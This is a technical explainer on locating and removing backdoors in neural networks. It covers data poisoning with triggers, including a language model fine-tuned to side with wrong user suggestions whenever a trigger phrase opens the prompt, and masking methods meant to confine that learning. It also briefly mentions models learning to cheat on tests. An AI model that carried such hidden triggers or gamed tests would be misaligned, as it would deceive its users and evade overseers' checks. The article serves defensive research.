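# Using gradient masks and parameter masks to find which weights learn a backdoor trigger

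## Backdoors, subnetworks and masks

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a neural network behave in a chosen way when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and normally otherwise. Testing on ordinary inputs does not reveal the backdoor, so anyone who downloads a model or pays another company to train one is at risk. Researchers try to find which weights hold the rule, both to delete it and to learn whether training could have confined it to a known set of weights. Their main tool is the mask, a list of zeros and ones (or values in between) that selects some of the network's weights.

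Most studies create the backdoor by poisoning the training data. In an example from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues), someone stamps a small white square in the bottom right corner of some images of handwritten digits, changes their labels to 4, and trains a classifier on the stamped and unstamped images together. The trained classifier labels a plain 7 as a 7 and a 7 with the square as a 4. The paper's definition requires the same trigger to work on arbitrary inputs, whereas an adversarial example is a distortion computed for one image that does not work on others. An adversarial example also works on an unmodified model, while a backdoor requires a change to the model, so it makes sense to look for a backdoor in the weights.

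Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) ran the original experiment in *BadNets*, using a network that classified MNIST digit images with 99.5% accuracy when trained without a backdoor. They used a single bright pixel as the trigger and tested all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. Across these pairs, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

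In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned (trained further) a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, on questions about capital cities in which the user often suggests an answer. Most examples taught the model to give the right capital whatever the user suggested. In 12.5% of the examples, the prompt opened with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with the user. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the prompt opens with the trigger phrase. Khilar also trained the model to give correct answers after decoy phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording, so that an unusual opening alone would not set off the behaviour.

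Two numbers describe such a model. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which it shows the backdoor behaviour. For a classifier with target class t:

ASR = (triggered inputs of other classes that the model assigns to t) / (all triggered inputs of other classes)

ASR counts only inputs from classes other than the target. If the target is 4, a 4 with a white square on it is still a 4, and a clean network will classify it as one. With ten equally common digits, including the 4s would give a clean network an ASR of about 10%, and no repair could lower that figure without damaging the network. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) excludes those inputs for this reason in its benchmark of 16 defences. Similarly, for language models, Khilar counts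 only agreement with wrong suggestions, because agreement with a right one can't be distinguished from knowing the answer. On 96 prompts of each kind, the backdoored models had an ASR near 1.00 and a clean accuracy of about 0.88.

A low ASR means little by itself, since a network that has stopped working also ignores the trigger. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Among papers from AI conferences, about 65% reported ASR but only 48% reported clean accuracy. For security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. When they reran a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, a large image benchmark, several drove clean accuracy to roughly zero. Dunnett and colleagues add a third measure, recovery accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model assigns to their true class, because a model can stop predicting the attacker's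 target class and still misclassify the input.

### Weights, gradients and a training step

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers in it, the weights. It works in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function. The outcome is the neuron's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer. Gu and colleagues write this for layer i as

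a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

where a stands for activations, w for weights, b for biases and φ for the non-linear function. After training the weights stay fixed, the same for every input, while the activations change with each input.

Training starts from random weights or from those of an existing model. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, runs them through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. Finally it moves every weight a little way against its gradient:

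θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.48. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

The loss and gradient on a batch are averages over its examples. If a batch contains a plain 7 labelled 7 and a 7 stamped with the trigger and labelled 4, both examples can change every weight, so ordinary training doesn't confine what the model learns from each to separate weights. A gradient mask can do this by setting an example's gradient to zero at the weights that example may not change.

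### Masks and what they select

A mask m is a list as long as θ, with entries between 0 and 1. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives the selected part, m * θ. The remainder is (1 − m) * θ. With four weights θ = (0.8, −0.3, 1.2, 0.1) and the mask m = (1, 0, 0, 1), the selected part is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.1) and the remainder is (0, −0.3, 1.2, 0).

The selected weights form a subnetwork. *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), which presents a software toolkit for this kind of analysis, uses "subnetwork" for any subset of weights or neurons and reserves "circuit" for a part of the model that performs some function. Any mask therefore yields a subnetwork, but it takes an experiment to show that the subnetwork performs a function.

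A hard mask contains only zeros and ones. A soft mask allows values in between, which makes it easier to find by gradient descent, because a small change in an entry makes a small change in the loss. But an entry of 0.5 halves a weight, and a network with rescaled weights is no longer a piece of the original. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, rejected soft masks because, with free scaling, the search might build a function that the trained network never had. They froze the weights and trained masks that were strictly zero or one whenever the network ran. Other methods start with a soft mask and end with a hard one. The toolkit of Lepori and colleagues has an option that gradually sharpens a soft mask during the search, and some of the pruning defences that Dunnett and colleagues survey use a threshold to round the mask to zeros and ones at the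 end. At least one keeps the soft mask, so its results describe a reweighted model.

Masks can also multiply activations. Setting a neuron's activation to zero has the same effect as deleting all its outgoing weights. A mask on weights can be more precise because it can remove a single connection. Csordás and colleagues compare neurons to wires, since two computations may pass through the same neuron but use different weights. A mask over weights could separate computations that a mask over neurons would show as overlapping.

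The analyst also chooses the size of the units to mask. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) applies one masking method to single weights, neurons and whole layers. The digit network in *BadNets* has about 280,000 weights, of which 13,200 are in its 48 convolutional filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image). A mask with one entry per filter therefore has only 48 entries. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the large units are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which are layers of neurons applied at each position. The models studied in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Searching over a few hundred large units takes far less compute, but each unit is more likely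 to contain something that the ordinary task also needs.

### Necessary, sufficient, selective

"The backdoor is in these weights" can mean three things. The weights are necessary if deleting or resetting them makes ASR collapse. They are sufficient if they can produce the backdoor elsewhere, for instance when copied into a clean model. They are selective if removing them preserves clean accuracy.

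A component can be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with logic gates. Activation patching overwrites some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from another run, but the same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a backdoor works like an AND gate, firing only if component A detects the left edge of the white square and component B detects the right edge. Removing either one disables the backdoor, but copying only one has no effect. If A and B instead each detect the whole square and either is enough, as in an OR gate, copying one works, but removing one changes nothing because the other takes over. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this second pattern can occur with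 any number of redundant parts from two upwards, so that patching any one of them flips the output but removing any one does not.

In Khilar's models, fine-tuning left a readable trace of the trigger in weights that were not necessary for the backdoor. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two kinds of model, a statistic computed from the changes to certain early-layer weights ranked one of the trigger's tokens (word pieces) first in the vocabulary. Yet when Khilar restored all of these weights to their values before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 0.97. In a 32-layer model, no window of four layers was necessary, although the first eight layers together were.

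Sufficiency is just as easy to overstate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses as a case study the inference from "changing this part changes the behaviour" to "this part is the mechanism", and points out that other parts may serve equally well. Sufficiency results for activations also may not carry over to weights. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an early attention head and a later neuron. Patching the later neuron's activation is enough to restore the answer, because that activation already contains the result of the earlier step. Copying only that neuron's weights into another model would not transfer that result. An insertion test on weights is therefore harder to pass than a patching test on activations.

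Studies of ordinary tasks show that the weights or units found for one task are sometimes specific to it and sometimes not. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two separate additions, found a mask for the first, and inverted it, which deleted every weight that the first addition used. In a recurrent network, accuracy on the first addition fell to 2% while the second stayed at 100%. In a plain feedforward network, the figures were 20% and 94%. Li and Subramani found much less selectivity in language models. For most of their six tasks, disabling the heads and blocks that the task relied on did more damage than disabling a random set of the same size and type, so those units were necessary. But disabling the units found for *other* tasks did nearly as much harm, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for one method of finding the units and 5.4 for another. Subnetworks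 of single neurons were considerably more specific. A claim that a whole layer "contains" a backdoor also needs to be checked for selectivity, since deleting a layer can break the backdoor simply by breaking the model.

### Where a trigger is learned and where it is computed

The weights that change when a network learns a backdoor may not be the ones that contribute most to its response when the trigger appears. For example, a pretrained image network may already have a filter that responds to bright corners, in which case poisoning only has to connect that filter to the label 4. The filter then helps compute the response to every triggered image, even though no triggered example changed it. Gradients and weight differences provide evidence about where the network learned the trigger, while activations provide evidence about where it computes the response.

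Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that looked dedicated to the trigger in their backdoored digit networks. A backdoored traffic-sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Those activations show where part of the computation happens, but not which weights had to change to produce it.

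Work on facts gives the clearest evidence that the layers carrying information at run time can be a poor guide to which weights to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used activation patching to estimate which layers carried each of 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned, then overwrote the facts by editing weights at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%. Backdoors may not behave just like facts, but the result is a good reason to distrust a map of activations as a guide to which weights to reset.

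### The models a controlled study needs

A controlled study trains two models from the same starting weights. The backdoored model is trained with the triggered examples, and the matched clean model is trained the same way without them. The shared starting weights matter because two networks that start from different random weights may both learn a filter for bright corners, but in position 3 in one and position 40 in the other. Subtracting or copying weights by position would then be meaningless.

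The clean model also shows what the trigger does without a backdoor. In the traffic-sign experiments of Gu and colleagues, a yellow square on the sign lowered a clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The accuracy of a detector with a backdoor that scrambled the label fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The first drop measures the damage the square does by covering part of the sign, which a reader would otherwise attribute to the backdoor.

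Comparison with a clean model matters even more for weight differences. Khilar scored how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's early-layer response to each token, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.78. Most of what such a score measures therefore has nothing to do with a backdoor. Khilar's clean and backdoored models shared a base, but the clean ones were trained on 8 examples per fact and the backdoored ones on 12, so the match was close but not exact.

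The whole procedure then needs repeating with several random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Changing the seed does not replace testing different triggers. Khilar's 14 backdoors came from six trigger designs, each trained two or three times. Running the mask-finding method on the matched clean model also helps. If the method returns a "backdoor subnetwork" there too, it is detecting something other than the backdoor. Abad and colleagues recommend that every defence paper report results on models without a backdoor, and found that most papers do not discuss such models.

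Outside the laboratory an analyst rarely has all of these models, and the available methods differ mainly in what they can do without.

| Family of methods | When it acts | What the analyst must have |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masks that confine triggered examples to chosen weights | During training | Labelled triggered examples |
| Traps for triggers that nobody has labelled | During training | The poisoned training data |
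| Learned pruning masks | After training | A little clean data |
| Comparison of weights | After training | A clean reference model |
| Insertion and removal tests | After training | A clean reference model and triggered test inputs |

Dunnett and colleagues cite evidence that one well-known pruning mask stops working with fewer than 100 clean images on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, and they caution that the threshold may differ elsewhere. Khilar's comparison of weights uses no examples of the backdoor, but it requires the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, five to establish what is normal and one as the reference.

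## How clean and triggered examples change the same weights

A training step on poisoned data combines two gradients. Suppose a fraction p of the examples in a batch contain the trigger. Let g_trig be the average gradient over those examples and g_clean the average over the rest. The gradient of the whole batch is

g = (1 − p) g_clean + p g_trig

A mask m splits each average into a part inside the mask and a part outside it, which gives four components:

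| | Inside the mask | Outside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Clean examples | (1 − p) m * g_clean | (1 − p) (1 − m) * g_clean |
| Triggered examples | p m * g_trig | p (1 − m) * g_trig |

If the mask marks the weights meant to hold the backdoor, the bottom right component is trigger learning in the unmarked weights. A gradient mask that lets triggered examples update only the marked weights removes this component and keeps the other three.

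Two measurements describe the split. One is the share of the triggered gradient inside the mask:

share = ‖m * g_trig‖² / ‖g_trig‖²

With a hard mask, the shares of the squared norm inside and outside the mask add up to 100%, but with a soft mask they do not. If a mask covers 5% of the weights and holds 5% of the squared norm, the norm is not concentrated in those weights, so the share is only meaningful relative to the mask's size.

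The other measurement is the cosine between g_clean and g_trig, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. A small step on the triggered examples changes the clean loss by about −η p (g_clean · g_trig), where η is the learning rate, so a negative cosine means that learning the trigger makes the ordinary task slightly worse. The cosine needs to be computed separately inside and outside the mask, because agreement on some weights can cancel out conflict on others. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree on the first weight and conflict on the second, so their overall cosine is 0.

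### A model with two weights

Consider a classifier with the score

score = a c + b t

where c is a clean feature equal to +1 or −1, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and a and b are the weights. A positive score means label +1. Clean examples have the label c. Training uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)) for label y, and starts from a = b = 0.

At that starting point, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −y/2. For a clean example, multiplying by c gives −0.5 for a, and multiplying by t = 0 gives 0 for b, so the average clean gradient is (−0.5, 0). A triggered example with c = −1 and label +1 gives (0.5, −0.5). Half of this gradient's squared norm comes from the clean weight a, where it directly opposes the clean gradient. The cosine between the two gradients is −0.25 / (0.5 × 0.71), or about −0.71. The changed label causes the conflict, since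 the same example without the trigger, still labeled +1, would give (0.5, 0), with a cosine of −1.

A gradient mask can let triggered examples change only b. The model gives a triggered input with c = −1 the score b − a, so the backdoor works once b exceeds a. Without the mask, each triggered example raises b and lowers a. With the mask, triggered examples no longer lower a, so a grows faster and b must grow larger to exceed it. If a tenth of the examples are triggered and the learning rate is 1, b overtakes a after about 40 steps without the mask, when both are near 2.5, and after about 57 steps with it, when both are near 3.9. The mask stops triggered examples from changing a, but a still affects the score of every triggered input.

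The same classifier can also be written with inputs (c + t)/√2 and (c − t)/√2 and weights w1 and w2. It can compute exactly the same functions as before, and gradient descent takes it through the same sequence of functions. But the clean gradient is now (−0.35, −0.35) and the triggered gradient is (0, 0.71). A mask on w2 alone contains 100% of the triggered gradient, although w2 matters as much to the clean task as w1 does. Because a mask selects whole weights, no mask can separate the clean feature from the trigger when a weight responds to a mixture of both.

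Some methods assume that the parameters do separate. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023), a paper on language models, divides the weights into "clean" and "poisonous" ones. It assumes that poisoned examples produce a much larger average squared gradient than clean examples on the poisonous weights, and a much smaller one on the clean weights. In the original two-weight model, the ratio of the poisoned average to the clean average on weight a is exactly 1 at the start. After 40 unmasked steps it is about 45, because the model has mostly learned the clean examples and their gradients have shrunk. By this criterion a would count as poisonous, even though it is the only weight the clean task uses.

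### Gradient conflict in deep networks

Measured conflict is much weaker than in the two-weight model. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports cosines for a robot-control model trained on data that was 1% poisoned. Clean and triggered examples both updated the same adapter, a small set of weights added to a pretrained model. The cosine was negative in 68% of cases, but its mean was only −0.10.

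A cosine near zero could mean that the two tasks use different weights, but there are other explanations. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, note that almost any two vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, and a network's gradient has one dimension per weight. A strong trigger also moves the cosine closer to zero. If t is 10 instead of 1 in the two-weight model, the triggered gradient becomes (0.5, −5). About 99% of its squared norm is then on b, and the cosine is −0.10, even though the push against a is as large as before. It therefore helps to compute the same cosine for examples with the wrong label but no trigger.

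Zhang, Cheng and colleagues scored 14 kinds of backdoor for orthogonality in ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 (*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, 2024). *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this property as orthogonality between the gradients of the backdoor task and those of the ordinary task. Orthogonality varies between backdoors, and according to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found existing defences particularly vulnerable to backdoors with low orthogonality.

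Even with p at 1%, the triggered part of the batch gradient can matter. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) points out that a constant trigger produces gradients that add up across a batch, while those from varied clean features partly cancel. The size of g_trig also changes during training. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoors and defences, found smaller gradient norms on poisoned examples when there were more of them or the trigger was stronger. Networks tend to learn such triggers early, and examples that a network already fits produce little gradient. A share or cosine measured at the end of training may therefore describe a gradient that is close to zero. Even early in training, neither measure describes the actual change to the weights, because many optimisers rescale each weight's update.

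### When training builds a trigger detector

The two-weight model receives the trigger as a ready-made input, but a real network has to learn to detect it from pixels or words. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) works out when poisoned training teaches a network to do this, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

Their inputs come from two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, one per class, centred at μ and −μ. The poisoning takes a fraction π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction v, and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single "quadratic neuron":

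f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + k

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares one feature of the input, u · x, and β sets how strongly the neuron responds to it. Training chooses w, β and the constant k to minimise squared error on unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear regime, in which β is fixed at zero, with a feature-learning regime. In the feature-learning regime, u already points along the trigger, adjusted for the shape of the noise, and training sets β.

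On clean data, β is zero even in the feature-learning regime. Poisoning switches it on. When the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes, and π is small,

β ≈ −π A² (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²))

A is how far the trigger moves an input, and S is how far each class centre lies from the boundary, both in units of the noise. The minus sign means that the model assigns inputs with a large value of the feature to the target class, and the neuron now detects the trigger.

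For example, when S = 1.5, A = 5 and π = 1%, the clean features contribute about +0.69 to the score of a typical triggered point, according to the paper's exact formulas. A negative score means the target class. In the linear regime, the trigger contributes −0.19, so the total stays positive and the backdoor usually fails. In the feature-learning regime, the linear response to the trigger is only −0.08, but the detector adds −0.89. After adding a small constant, the total is about −0.25, so the typical triggered point is assigned to the target class.

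The difference between the linear regime and feature learning grows as poisoned examples become rarer. The trigger's effect on the score is initially proportional to πA² in the linear regime, while the detector's effect is proportional to πA⁴. If π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times stronger to keep the same ASR in the linear regime, but only about 3.2 times stronger with feature learning. In both regimes, poisoning changes clean accuracy only by order π².

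In the example, setting β to zero brings the typical triggered point back to a score of about +0.64 and barely affects the clean task, so a mask on this one parameter isolates most of the backdoor. The linear regime has no such parameter, because the response to the trigger is part of w, the vector that also classifies clean inputs.

The clean separation depends on u aligning with the trigger. β is proportional to the overlap between u and v, which is almost zero in high dimensions if u is random and training never changes it. At π = 1%, the detector dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly a third of its maximum. Fixing u in advance is an idealisation, so Seddik and Seddik also trained u together with the other parameters in one setting. The overlap was 0.95 of its maximum for a moderate trigger and 0.64 for a very strong one.

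All of these formulas are proved for one neuron and Gaussian data, and the main experiments stay close to those assumptions. Seddik and Seddik fitted Gaussians to pairs of image classes, such as the digits 3 and 8, and trained on 10,000 points sampled from the fitted Gaussians, not on the images. The required trigger strength scaled as the theory predicts. With digits, π = 1% and α = 1, they report an ASR of 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 without. But clean accuracy also differed, 0.97 against 0.85, although the theory predicts the same clean accuracy for both models, so the detector may not account for the whole gap in ASR. They also trained a neural network with its features frozen and again with its features free to change. The second version needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate tested, but this result is only empirical.

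### Trigger strength and model flexibility

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and testing. Flynn and colleagues vary the strength in training and hold the test trigger fixed, and they find that a stronger training trigger can produce a weaker backdoor. They study linear classifiers on Gaussian data when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. For squared loss, the alignment between the learned weights and the trigger direction has the form

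alignment = Kα / (B + Cα²)

with positive constants K, B and C. It rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls. The reason is easiest to see in the two-weight model. If the training trigger has t = 10, b only has to exceed a/10 for the model to fit the triggered examples. Their gradients then fade and b stops growing, so a test trigger with t = 1 may be too weak to change the label. A small weight change therefore does not imply that the training trigger was faint.

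Clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, because triggered examples that are easy to fit interfere less with the clean task. This effect depends on limited data. In a calculation for two CIFAR-10 classes, noise from the finite sample made up about 20% of the variance in the score, and without that noise clean accuracy would not rise with trigger strength.

A trigger is most effective along the direction in which clean data vary least. This may help explain why a square in the corner of a digit image works so well, since those pixels are nearly always blank. Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is more effective along a direction of large variance, but their own formula divides by the variance, which is consistent with Flynn and colleagues instead.

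Flynn and colleagues prove all three results for squared loss, assuming that the trigger direction is unrelated to the class difference. They also prove the peak in alignment for a broader family of convex losses. They observed the same three patterns, but did not prove them, in 25 runs of ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) derives how the weights of a linear regression align with the poison, but likewise states that its theory does not extend to deep networks.

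How much the weights have to change also depends on how flexible the model is. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) gradually raised the weight of the loss on triggered examples from 0 to 1 and tracked the loss on triggered test inputs. For models with convex losses, they also measured the length of the weight vector and how far it turned from its clean position. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor. In one trained directly on images of 7s and 1s, the weights visibly grew in the bottom right corner, where the trigger was. Each weight in such a classifier belongs to one pixel, so dividing the parameters comes close to dividing the features.

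A more flexible classifier, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, could learn the backdoor without its weights growing notably. When Cinà and colleagues restricted its flexibility, it behaved like the linear models. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights, generally slowed backdoor learning, and some settings gave high clean accuracy with a largely ineffective backdoor. The size of the weight change is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has learned a backdoor, unless the compared models are equally flexible.

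They did not measure weight changes in deep networks, where a weight's effect depends on its layer. For these networks they report only accuracy and how fast the loss on triggered inputs fell. With 5% poisoning and 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the backdoor worked on 42% of triggered inputs in ResNet-18 and 72% in the larger ResNet-50. Their measure of learning speed hardly distinguishes the two networks, since both scored above 0.995 out of 1.

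### Weights and biases in the final layer

The final layer of a classifier is the one place in a deep network where the triggered gradient has a simple exact form. Earlier layers turn an input x into a list of features f(x), and the final layer gives class i the score w_i · f(x) + b_i. For a triggered input x' with target class t, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write the gradients of the usual cross-entropy loss as

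gradient for w_t = (q_t − 1) f(x')

gradient for b_t = q_t − 1

where q_t is the probability that the model currently gives to the target class. Early in training q_t is small, so both factors are close to −1. Each triggered example pushes the bias b_t up and moves w_t towards the whole feature vector f(x'), including the features of the original image. As in the two-weight model, part of the update falls on features that the clean task uses.

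If ten classes are equally common among the clean examples and an untrained network gives each a probability of 0.1, the clean gradients on b_t, the bias of the target class, cancel because a tenth of the clean examples contribute −0.9 each and the rest contribute +0.1 each. Each triggered example contributes −0.9. If a tenth of the batch is triggered, the average gradient is −0.09, so b_t rises at the first training step. Any surplus of examples labelled t would also raise b_t, so a high bias can also reflect unbalanced classes.

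Whether the backdoor mainly raises the weights or the bias varies. Yu and colleagues write the features of a triggered input as f(x) + δ, where δ is the shift that the trigger causes. The advantage of class t over another class j is then

(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j)

and training can increase it through the second term or the third. They suggest that if δ is large, w_t grows in the direction of δ. If δ is small, larger weights achieve little, so training adjusts a few components of w_t or raises the bias. Their examples fit this only partly. In five CIFAR-10 models, triggered inputs formed a separate cluster of features, which indicates a large δ. The target-class weights were clearly raised in three of them but not in the other two, and one of those two had the raised bias instead. In some models without a separate cluster, the target class still had the largest weights.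 The gradient formulas are exact, but the account of where the change goes is an interpretation of a few trained networks.

There is much broader evidence that backdoors usually leave some trace in the final layer. Yu and colleagues built a detector from statistics of that layer's weights and biases. After tuning it on a separate set of clean and backdoored models, they tested it on 4,320 backdoored image models and 382 clean ones, covering 12 architectures. It flagged 97.2% of the backdoored models and 4.2% of the clean ones. On a smaller set, it found 97% of the backdoored models, while a rule based only on the average weight of each class found 64%. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) instead feeds random feature vectors into the final layer and looks for a class that receives unusually high probability. In a backdoored model, that class tends to be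 the target class.

A backdoor that leaves a trace in the final layer may also change weights elsewhere. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes both local and global weight changes in backdoored models, and suggests that the changes may be more pronounced in shallow networks because fewer layers share them. The final layer is also a poor place to remove the backdoor. If the target class is the digit 4, the weights in w_t that respond to the trigger are also used to recognise ordinary 4s, so resetting all of them would remove both the backdoor and the model's ability to recognise that digit.

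## Restricting triggered examples to chosen weights during training

If some of the triggered examples are labelled, a gradient mask can confine what the network learns from them to a set of weights reserved for that purpose. Deleting those weights after training should then remove the backdoor. The procedure has five steps:

1. Reserve a small set of weights, for instance a few neurons in every layer.
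2. Let the labelled triggered examples update only the reserved weights.
3. Switch the reserved weights off for some examples known to be clean, so that the other weights learn to do the ordinary task alone.
4. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.
5. Measure ASR and clean accuracy with the reserved weights in place and again without them.

The procedure is useful when only some of the triggered examples are labelled. If all of them were labelled, one could discard them and train a clean model. Discarding only the labelled ones leaves the rest in the data, and a network can learn a backdoor from few examples. The hope is that once the reserved weights respond to the trigger, unlabelled triggered examples will mostly update those weights too, a tendency called absorption. Researchers developed the procedure to remove knowledge, such as biology, or habits, such as cheating on tests,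 so most of the evidence does not involve triggers.

### Gradient routing

The method comes from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training computes gradients by working backwards through the network's operations. The derivative of the loss at one operation, v, is a sum over the operations u that take v's output as input. Gradient routing multiplies each term of that sum by a number α, which can differ from one training example to the next:

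D(v) = Σ_u α(v,u) × D(u) × ∂u/∂v

Here D(v) is the routed derivative of the loss at v, and D is 1 at the loss itself. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks the gradient along that connection. The forward pass does not change. In code, the method takes one line per layer:

x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()

The detach function returns the same numbers, but the backward pass treats them as constants. With activations (0.7, 0.2) and the mask (1, 0), the next layer still receives (0.7, 0.2), but only the first neuron passes a gradient back.

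Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses an MNIST digit into 32 numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Digits 0 to 4 could update only one half of the encoding, and digits 5 to 9 only the other half. They also penalised large values in the encoding to encourage specialisation. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder on only the half reserved for 5 to 9, without letting it change the encoding. The decoder reconstructed those digits but gave nearly the same output for all digits from 0 to 4. This separation does not happen by default, since an autoencoder trained on only one group of digits learns an encoding from which a decoder can also reconstruct the other group.

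The deletion test, called Expand, Route, Ablate, used a language model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The target stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. The researchers added neurons to certain layers and, on selected tokens of the labelled target stories, lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When only some of the target stories had labels, the method raised the loss on target stories more than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 target stories. The loss on other stories also rose, in proportion to the amount of data routed.

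A larger experiment shows why the other weights need to be trained to work without the chosen ones. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the neurons were necessary for virology but not specific to it. After fine-tuning on web text and retraining on two virology examples, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text. The deletion therefore affected virology more than other text only after this further training.

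### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, build that practice into training. Their variant, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as targeted | Whole network | Gradients of unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved only |
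| Known to be ordinary | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | All |

For a backdoor, the targeted data would be the labelled triggered examples. Unlabelled examples must run through the whole network, because if the reserved weights were off for an unlabelled triggered example, the other weights would have to learn the trigger. Cloud and colleagues saw this kind of failure in DEMix, an older method with separate modules for labelled target stories and for everything else. Deleting the target module removed the target knowledge only when every target story had a label.

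SGTM also masks the gradients of parameters, while the line of code above masks the gradients of activations. An MLP block multiplies its input by one weight matrix to compute its neurons' activations, then multiplies those by a second matrix, the down-projection. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation stops updates to the weights leading into that neuron, but not to the down-projection weights leading out of it, because their gradients do not pass back through the activation. Targeted examples can therefore still change some unreserved weights.

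Masking activation gradients also distorts learning in earlier layers. Suppose raising an earlier activation by 1 raises the loss by 1 through a reserved neuron and lowers it by 3 through an unreserved one. The true slope is −2, so training should raise the activation. If the mask blocks the unreserved neuron, the earlier layer receives a slope of +1 and training lowers the activation instead. SGTM avoids this by computing every gradient normally, then zeroing those of the unreserved weights. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, a model trained on filtered data took only a fifth of its training to reach about the same losses that the older variant, which masks activation gradients, had at the end.

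Parameter masking requires separate backward passes for triggered and clean examples, because a parameter's gradient is normally already averaged over the batch. An activation mask can vary within a batch, since each example has its own activations.

In their first test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer. With 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, SGTM gave a higher Spanish loss, at any given English loss, than filtering out the labelled 99%. It learned English slightly less well, ending at about the English loss that the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

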